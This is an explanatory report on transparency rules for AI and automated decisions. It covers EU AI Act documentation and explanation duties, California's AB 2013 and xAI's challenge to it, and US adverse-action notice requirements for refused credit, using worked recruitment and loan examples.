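The index measures disclosure, so scorers check whether a company's statement meets the criteria for an indicator but do not audit the statement. IBM, for example, earns a point for saying that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find such a figure very hard to estimate. The high rate of agreement between the two scorers suggests that the criteria are clear, but does not show whether IBM's figure is right.

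A company can also earn some points without disclosing the information. If it doesn't know how much energy its training used because it rented the computers, it gets the point for saying so and naming the company that does know. This is fair to the developer, but the public doesn't learn the figure.

The total also doesn't indicate how useful the disclosures are. Every indicator counts equally, so publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies do, adds as much to the total as publishing the size of the training data. Someone choosing a model for recruitment should look at the scores for data and risks before the total. Like a model card, the index doesn't cover the reasons for a particular decision.

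### Four duties under the EU AI Act

Wan and colleagues found that market pressure alone was unlikely to bring improvement on many of the topics where disclosure was worst. Article 53 of the EU AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. It imposes four documentation duties on developers of general-purpose models, but only one requires a public document.

| Duty | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
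| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Design, size, training methods, data, computing power and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for downstream companies (Annex XII) | Abilities and limits, accepted inputs and outputs, how to connect the model to other software, type and origin of the data | Companies that build AI systems on the model |
| Copyright policy | How the developer complies with EU copyright law, including opt-outs by copyright holders | The Act doesn't require publication |
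| Summary of training content | Main sources of the data, on an official template | The public |

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can obtain more information about training data than downstream companies can. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what the Office can request, and Annex XII lists what developers must give downstream companies. Both cover the type and origin of the data and how the developer cleaned it. Only Annex XI covers the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, and its methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias. A company that builds recruitment software on the model could use the information about detecting bias and unsuitable sources, but Annex XII doesn't entitle the company to it.

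Most developers can fulfil the first two duties with the Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice written by 13 independent experts. The form combines the two annexes and marks which items go to the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Developers who sign the code agree to keep the form up to date. The code encourages them to consider publishing some or all of it, but neither the code nor the Act requires them to.

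Under the EU AI Act, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce technical documentation for regulators or information for downstream developers, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk above a set amount of training compute. Developers of every general-purpose model must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

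The Commission's template for the summary has three parts. The first identifies the model and its developer and gives the types of data, with their sizes in broad ranges. The second covers the sources: public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. For web pages, the developer names its crawlers, states when they collected the data and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies can list fewer. The third part describes how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

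This is much more than the two system cards contained. A newspaper could learn that a developer had taken a large amount of text from its site, although not which articles. A small site would probably fall outside the top 10%, so its owner would learn nothing. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights while trade secrets stay protected. The summary is not intended for people who have been refused a loan.

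These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU delayed many of the Act's other rules in July 2026 but not these, as the law firm Cooley explains. The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

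The July amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Its powers over these systems include remote and on-site inspections. When one company builds recruitment software on another's model, supervision of the software and the model is still mostly split between different authorities.

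Of the 13 companies in the index, seven had signed the whole code by December 2025. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed any of it. Companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11 points higher on average, but this is weak evidence that signing improves disclosure, because the code came out after the researchers had started work, and Mistral, the only EU company in the index, scored 18 despite signing all of it. Wan and colleagues expect the public summary to have more effect, because it is compulsory and covers the topics on which companies disclose least.

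### California's training-data law

California requires a public summary too. Its law AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, set out the twelve topics it has to cover:

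1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, with ranges or estimates allowed for datasets that keep changing
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include copyrighted or similarly protected material, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
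8. Whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. When the collection took place, and whether it is continuing
11. When the developer first used the data
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022 that are available to the public in California, even for free. It exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model, for example by training it further, also counts as a developer. The law wouldn't cover the loan formula or a recruitment tool that only ranks candidates, because neither generates content. It would probably cover a public chatbot that answers questions about loans.

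AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that California will probably enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law, and that the state's justice department has asked for money to do so.

The first summaries are brief. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and groups the data into public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The GPT-5 system card has almost the same categories, but the summary adds synthetic data and a rough starting date for collection, 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok model on her drawings might find a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works.

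Neither company's categories give much information about the first topic on the list, the sources or owners of the datasets. Whether the companies comply depends on how much detail a "high-level" summary needs, and much of xAI's lawsuit also depends on that.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It published its summary the next day, describing it as one that revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. It has also sued Colorado over a separate AI law.

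In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that developers spend heavily to find good training data that their competitors don't use, since a model with unusual data can give answers that others can't. Publishing the sources, it argues, would therefore help rivals copy or improve on the model. The company also argues that customers care about how well a model performs and would gain little from technical details about datasets.

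xAI therefore argues that California's AB 2013 takes its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets. xAI argues first that forced publication destroys a secret outright, so the state has to pay whatever its reasons. It also argues that the law would still be a taking if a court weighed the economic harm and the company's reasonable expectations against the state's aims. Monsanto lost the part of its case about data it had submitted when disclosure was already allowed, so timing may matter for models that xAI trained before California passed AB 2013 in September 2024.

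California replies that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. Judge Jesus Bernal found the second point persuasive when he refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It could try again with specifics, since courts can receive trade secrets under seal.

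If the summary xAI posted is detailed enough to comply with the law, then the law hasn't forced the company to reveal any secrets. xAI therefore has to argue that the law demands more, while the state says it requires only a high-level account. xAI won on one point. The state wouldn't rule out taking action over the posted summary, so the judge agreed that the company faced a credible threat of enforcement and had the right to sue.

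The free speech argument came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. California argues that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that they help people compare systems and judge where a model's biases might come from. Courts usually review rules about such commercial speech less strictly.

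Judge Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they give people information about something they might buy or use. He applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. According to PPC Land, he found that it strained credulity to say no consumer could use information about training data. He was less sure whether the law required more than necessary, because neither side had yet produced much evidence. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood required for an injunction.

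Few people choosing a chatbot will compare the dates on which two companies collected their data, but California's case doesn't depend on every customer reading the summaries. Bandy and Vincent's study of BookCorpus showed that a few researchers with access to a dataset can find problems that thousands of users would miss, and journalists could pass such findings on. California's case is weaker when a summary is as general as OpenAI's, because researchers can learn very little from it. More detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's claim about trade secrets.

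xAI also called the law too vague, since it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended. The judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He left open some harder questions, such as whether a developer must describe the data behind another company's model that it has built into its own system. For a company that builds on a general-purpose model, this could decide whether it can comply at all, because it may not have the information.

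The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its reply, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief supporting the state that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports.

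The court had published no decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to temporarily suspend enforcement against xAI, and Judge Bernal has paused the main case until the court rules. Developers still have to publish their summaries.

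## The European Union's technical file for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classes systems built for specific, sensitive purposes as high-risk and sets further rules for them. Their developers must write a technical file to show the authorities how the system works and how it meets the Act's requirements.

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells retailers a tool that scores and ranks job applicants using their applications and a short online test. A supermarket chain uses it on 200 applicants and interviews the top 20. The applicant ranked 43rd receives a rejection.

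The tool is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A tool that only converted CVs to a common layout could be exempt, since that is a narrow procedural task. Its developer would still have to document why the exemption applied and register the tool in an EU database. Cooley reports that the European Commission wanted to drop this registration, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form.

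### What the developer writes

The developer must write the file before selling the tool and then keep it up to date. Under the amended rule in the European Commission's *Article 11*, smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine points. This selection shows what those points could mean for the ranking tool.

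| Annex IV asks for | Possible entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose and version | Ranks applicants for shop and warehouse jobs; version 3.1 |
| Design choices and assumptions | Predicts who will stay for a year, on the assumption that people who stay are good at the job |
| Training data and its origin | 40,000 past applications from six retailers |
| Labelling and cleaning | "Suitable" means hired and still employed after a year; the developer removed incomplete CVs |
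| Test results | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, with signed and dated reports |
| Human oversight | What recruiters need to see in order to interpret a rank |
| Known risks | The tool may treat a career break as a lack of experience |
| Monitoring after sale | How the developer will collect results from employers |

The developer must give reasons for its main design choices, which can expose a weakness that test results would not show. An inspector who read the labelling entry would see that the tool counts someone who left after ten months to care for a child as an unsuitable hire. The tool could predict this label accurately and still be bad at identifying suitable applicants.

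Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for the part on training data but doesn't prescribe the questions that Gebru and colleagues proposed. It also requires the information that developers most often leave out of public model cards, such as limitations and accuracy for particular groups. But the developer doesn't have to publish the file. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. No outside body checks the file for a recruitment tool before the tool goes on sale, so the developer of the ranking tool does its own assessment and signs a declaration that the tool complies.

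### Data and bias

Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where employers will use the tool, so applications for warehouse jobs in Poland may be a poor basis for ranking shop assistants in Ireland. The developer must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

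Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act by adding Article 4a, which sets the conditions for using such data. The developer may use it only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. The developer must restrict access to the data, record why it was needed, and delete it after correcting the bias.

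The amendment also lets employers use sensitive data to look for bias, but doesn't require them to. Nobody may pass the data on. The supermarket chain could therefore test the tool on its own applicants, but couldn't send data on their ethnicity to the developer for a repeat test.

### Logs and instructions

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* quotes the Act's three purposes for these logs: to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to help the developer monitor it after sale, and to help the deployer monitor its operation. The purposes don't include helping a rejected applicant, but a log that recorded each applicant's data, score and tool version would still be useful in a dispute.

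Even a detailed log of the tool may leave out how people used it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which records of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. In the example, the log could show that the tool ranked the applicant 43rd without showing whether a recruiter opened her application.

The employer receives instructions for use under Article 13. The instructions cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, they also cover its performance for particular groups and its training data. The article also requires the developer to design the tool so that employers can interpret its results and use them properly.

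The developer must keep the technical file, including the instructions, for ten years after the tool goes on the market, according to a guide to the Act by Flux Point Studios, a software company. The developer and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the applicant first questions her rejection after eight months, the general description of the tool should still exist, but the record of her own score may not.

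Employers may also have trouble finding logs they have kept. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Who may read the file

The file's main reader is the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, or the AI Office for the systems it supervises.

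An equality body that suspects discrimination can see the file if its work requires it. Under the 2026 amendment, it requests the file from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the developer if necessary. The equality body can still ask the developer directly if other laws give it that power.

The Act also gives some companies access to technical documentation. If the supermarket chain used a general chatbot to rank applicants, it would probably become the developer of a high-risk system and have to write its own technical file. The chatbot's maker would then have to disclose known failures, allow technical access for testing and provide enough documentation to assess compliance. The maker could avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

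Neither the applicant nor a chain that simply buys the ranking tool has a right under the Act to see the technical file. Authorities that obtain the file must keep it confidential. Article 78 protects trade secrets, including source code, and lets authorities request only information that is strictly necessary for their work. Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, so this protection took effect before the duty to write a technical file.

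### What the applicant receives

The applicant first gets a notice. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. The notice needn't name the tool or give reasons. An employer that uses such a system on its existing staff, for example to choose whom to promote, must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

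An applicant who learns the tool's name can look it up in the EU database, which is mostly open to the public. The developer's entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and the instructions for use. She could learn from these instructions that the tool is less accurate for some groups. The entry doesn't show which private employers use the tool. Public authorities have to register their own use, and the Act forbids them to use a high-risk system that isn't in the database.

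Finally, she can ask the employer for an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The employer might usefully tell her that the tool ranked all 200 applicants, that recruiters read only the top 20 applications, and that a two-year career break and a low test score lowered her rank the most.

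Several conditions limit this right:

- The system must be on the Annex III list, and systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.
- The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output. A recruiter who claims to have read every application and ignored the ranking could dispute this.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. Losing the chance of a job would probably qualify.
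- The person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- The right gives way wherever another EU law already provides it, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may for fully automated decisions and the Consumer Credit Directive may for loans.

Article 86 still has a role in recruitment despite the last limit, because it covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a ranking. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, says legal opinion has moved towards finding a right to explanation in the GDPR too. Article 86 would add less if courts interpreted that GDPR right broadly.

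Article 86 doesn't require the employer to justify the decision. According to the Act's preamble (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would take more than a list of factors. The applicant might also need to know that the tool penalises career breaks and how often it underrates people who have had one.

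### The delay

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 10 to 13 and 26, among others. They now apply to stand-alone systems such as the ranking tool from 2 December 2027 (16 months later than planned), and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 (12 months later than planned).

A developer that sells the first copy of a tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same design without a technical file until it makes a significant change. Such tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

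The main argument for the delay is that the harmonised standards were not ready in July 2026. These official technical specifications turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones, and the Act presumes that a developer who follows them complies. Many countries had also been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Developers would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" data meant, and different countries might have judged the same tool differently. The amendment also cites the cost of complying without this guidance.

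The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards could be late again. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026). Its template for the monitoring plan, part of the technical file, isn't due until September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

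Developers can write a technical file without using harmonised standards. In that case, Annex IV requires them to describe their own solutions and any other standards they used. Templates are also available. *TechOps*, by Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, found that earlier templates didn't fully meet the Act's requirements and provides open-source replacements with examples.

Waiting also makes some records harder to produce. A developer can write a risk assessment in 2027, but it may no longer know who labelled the applications it collected in 2024. Bandy and Vincent had this problem when they tried to document BookCorpus years after its creation. Applicants also don't get the notice that Article 26 would have required from August 2026, and developers have a reason to release tools before the deadline and avoid changing them. The late standards are a good reason to postpone detailed compliance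 checks, but a weak reason to postpone a simple notice, which doesn't depend on any technical standard.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The postponed duties for high-risk systems are all in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment didn't change its date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In the online edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86* gives that date and *Article 26* gives the postponed dates. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. On this reading, the applicant can already demand an explanation, although the employer doesn't yet have to tell her that it uses the tool.

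An employer could object that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule making Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which makes clear which systems it covers.

The second objection is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act binds developers and deployers of high-risk systems already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design changes significantly from that date. If that date is December 2027, the exemption covers every recruitment tool now in use, and it extends to Article 86. The applicant could point out that the preamble describes the exemption mainly as extra time for developers, and that an explanation from an employer requires no redesign. But the article refers to the whole Act and includes deployers.

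Article 86 is in force, but Article 111 probably prevents most people from relying on it before December 2027. If a court reads Article 111 this way, an employer could keep using an unchanged tool after that date without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Until a court decides, it is safer for an applicant to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

### Matching explanation methods to the Act

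If the employer does have to explain a ranking, it needs a way to find out which facts affected it. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten common methods that work on many kinds of model. A legal expert on the team first worked out what each article requires of an explanation. For Article 86, it should:

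- name only the inputs that affected the result, and miss none of those that did
- stay much the same for similar applicants
- resist manipulation (a partial requirement, with half weight)
- be short

The researchers then scored each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They divided each score by five, averaged the results within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and brevity), and then averaged the three groups. SHAP, for example, gets (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.80. The same formula gives these results for six of the methods under Article 86.

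| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHAP | A number for each input's contribution | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | The fewest features that settle the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
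| DiCE | Several counterfactual explanations | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple formula that holds near one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP, a form of feature attribution, also came first for the technical file and for the information employers need. The differences among the next four methods under Article 86 are too small to matter. Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and got the same ranking, but they didn't run the same test on the property scores, which depend more on judgement. SHAP's two top marks for faithfulness are based on exact calculation, and the faster approximations can be less accurate. If those marks fell from 5 to 3, SHAP would score 0.67 and drop just below Anchors.

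The researchers don't treat a high score as proof that a method complies with the law. All ten methods explain a model's output, but Article 86 also covers the system's role in the procedure. SHAP could show that a career break lowered the applicant's score, but not that the recruiters stopped reading after number 20.

### The employer's duty and the developer's evidence

Article 86 makes the employer responsible for the explanation, but the developer has much of the evidence. Calculating SHAP values requires running the model many times on altered versions of the application. An employer that sees only a ranked list on the developer's website can't do this. It also can't check whether the tool underrates people with career breaks unless the instructions include that result or the employer runs its own test.

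The Act partly deals with this problem by requiring developers to make the output interpretable and to describe in the instructions any features that help explain it. But an employer who knows that a higher score means a longer expected stay can interpret a ranking well enough to use it and still be unable to tell an applicant why she came 43rd. Article 25 requires companies that supply a model or component to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the developer of a high-risk system. The developer has no matching duty to help an employer answer a request under Article 86.

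Making the employer answer still makes sense, because it decided to interview only 20 people and knows whether a recruiter looked further down the list, while the developer probably knows neither of these things. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, already covers how to respond to requests under Article 86. An employer could respond better if its contract required the developer to supply reasons for each score, keep the logs and help with requests by a deadline.

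Without such a contract, the employer may be able to tell the applicant little more than her rank. She could complain to the market surveillance authority, which can read the technical file and may find that the developer knew about the problem with career breaks. The authority could then order the developer to correct the tool. But Article 78 may prevent the authority from showing her the test results, and the Act doesn't entitle her to a new decision on her application.

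## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Since 1977, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The requirement applies whether a loan officer, a formula or a neural network made the decision.

### A duty from the 1970s

Before the Act, credit managers relied on intuition. They often assumed that women managed money badly or would stop earning when they had children, and they usually wanted a man to co-sign, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Lenders had begun using statistical scoring in the mid-twentieth century, partly to reduce such bias, but some of the data reflected the same assumptions.

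Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex or marital status. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, the 1976 amendments extended the ban to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and added the duty to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the Act, says in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that this duty is meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and to help applicants use the reasons to improve their credit or get a mistake corrected.

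The duty arises whenever a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing or withdrawing credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and declining to lend substantially the amount requested. The duty applies however the lender reached its decision, so Congress didn't have to amend the Act when lenders adopted machine learning.

### What the lender must send

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it can include the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer, so the reasons may arrive up to four months after the application.

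Under Regulation B, which the CFPB publishes the relevant part of as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so in the loan example "you scored 300 and needed 350" would not comply, even though it would be true. "Missed payments" would be specific enough.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several points:

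- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment is unclear. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.
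- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Four is therefore the usual maximum, though not a legal limit.
- If an application passes the scoring stage and a member of staff then refuses it, the reasons must come from that person's review. If the score was inconclusive, they must come from both stages.

Unlike the right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, this duty applies whether or not the lender relied on the software, though that reliance affects where the reasons come from.

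The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a decision relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file on someone's debts and payments. The U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* covers "any person" who uses such a report against someone, so the law applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. They must name the bureau and tell the person about the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it.

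A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The usual maximum is four factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. The Federal Reserve Board (2011), which was then responsible for Regulation B, added the score to the regulation's model letters so that lenders could comply with both laws in one document.

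The key factors explain the bureau's score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, so a lender can't use one list in place of the other. For example, an applicant's credit score might be low mainly because of large card balances, while the lender refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's income.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires the lender to keep the application, the information it used, the notice and the reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant, more than four times the six-month minimum for logs in the EU AI Act. But a lender that decides entirely by computer can keep only the data it entered, not the whole application. The rule doesn't expressly mention the model version or the pass mark, so an investigator might find the applicant's four facts without the formula that turned them into a score of 300.

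### Two ways to choose the reasons

The commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons and describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of other applicants, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. One method uses the average for applicants "whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants.

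Suppose the lender in the example has these averages:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Recent credit applications | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Years at address | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Each missed payment costs 40 points. The refused applicant therefore lost 40 points on this factor, while those who just passed lost an average of 10, which makes a shortfall of 30. All applicants lost an average of 20, so the shortfall against them is 20. The same calculation for the other factors gives these results:

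| Factor | Shortfall against applicants who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed payments | **30** | 20 |
| Recent credit applications | **15** | 15 |
| Years at address | 5 | **30** |
| Income | 4 | **40** |
| Total | 54 | 105 |

The totals are correct, because the average scores of the two groups are 354 and 405, and the applicant scored 300.

If the lender gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with those who just passed produces "missed payments" and "recent credit applications", while comparing the applicant with all applicants produces "income" and "length of residence". The two letters have no reason in common, even though the applicant, the formula and the decision are the same. Both methods are officially acceptable.

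The lists differ because people who just passed also have modest incomes, so income hardly separates them from the refused applicant. The average for all applicants includes many people with high incomes who have lived at one address for years. A lender whose model used only four factors could avoid the problem by listing them all, but real models use far more, so the choice of comparison group can determine which factors the applicant hears about.

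This choice affects what an applicant can do next. With no missed payments and one fewer recent application, the applicant would score 355 and pass. Someone who received the other letter might try to earn more instead, and would need an income of 55 thousand to pass on that change alone. The lender doesn't have to include the pass mark or the points in either letter, so neither applicant could work this out.

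The reasons listed in the letter also affect whether the applicant discovers an error. Suppose the missed payment never happened. A letter that gives "missed payments" as a reason would alert the applicant. A letter about income and length of residence wouldn't, although the applicant might still find the error by ordering the free credit report. Correcting it would raise the score only to 340, so the lender could still refuse the loan.

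A lender may also use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either method in the commentary. This standard is loose, because those two methods can give completely different results. Lenders that use machine learning often need another method, because in many machine learning models the effect of one input depends on the others, so there are no separate points for each input to compare. These lenders can use a feature attribution method such as SHAP, but they still have to choose a baseline.

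### Complex models and standard forms

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender that can't work out why its model refuses people therefore can't lawfully rely on that model alone to refuse them.

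The 2023 circular dealt with standard forms. Regulation B includes sample letters with a checklist of common reasons. The bureau warned that a lender breaks the law by ticking the closest reason if it isn't the real one. If the real reason isn't listed, the lender has to change the form or write that reason under "other".

The circular gave examples involving data that applicants might not expect a lender to use. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop or goods. In 2008, for example, the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit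 partly because they had shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The bureau withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The bureau gave three reasons: it wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding documents. It said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but made no specific objection to either circular. It also said that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

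Lenders' duties didn't change, because the circulars had only interpreted existing law. The 2023 circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements. The Act requires lenders to give specific reasons, Regulation B bars them from citing only a failed score, and the official commentary contains the "age of automobile" example. The warning about ticking the nearest box came from an appendix to the regulation.

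But lenders and applicants lost the examples about professions and shopping, which apply the general rule to the kinds of data that machine learning can use. They also have less reason to expect the bureau to act on a vague letter. Other authorities, including banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission, can still enforce the Act, and applicants can sue.

### What changed in July 2026

A lender can discriminate by treating people differently on purpose, or through disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without a good business reason. Regulation B recognised disparate impact as a ground for a claim from 1977 until 21 July 2026, when amendments took effect stating that the Act doesn't provide for such claims. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected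 group.

The amendments also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. They did not change the rules on notices and record retention, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the amendments.

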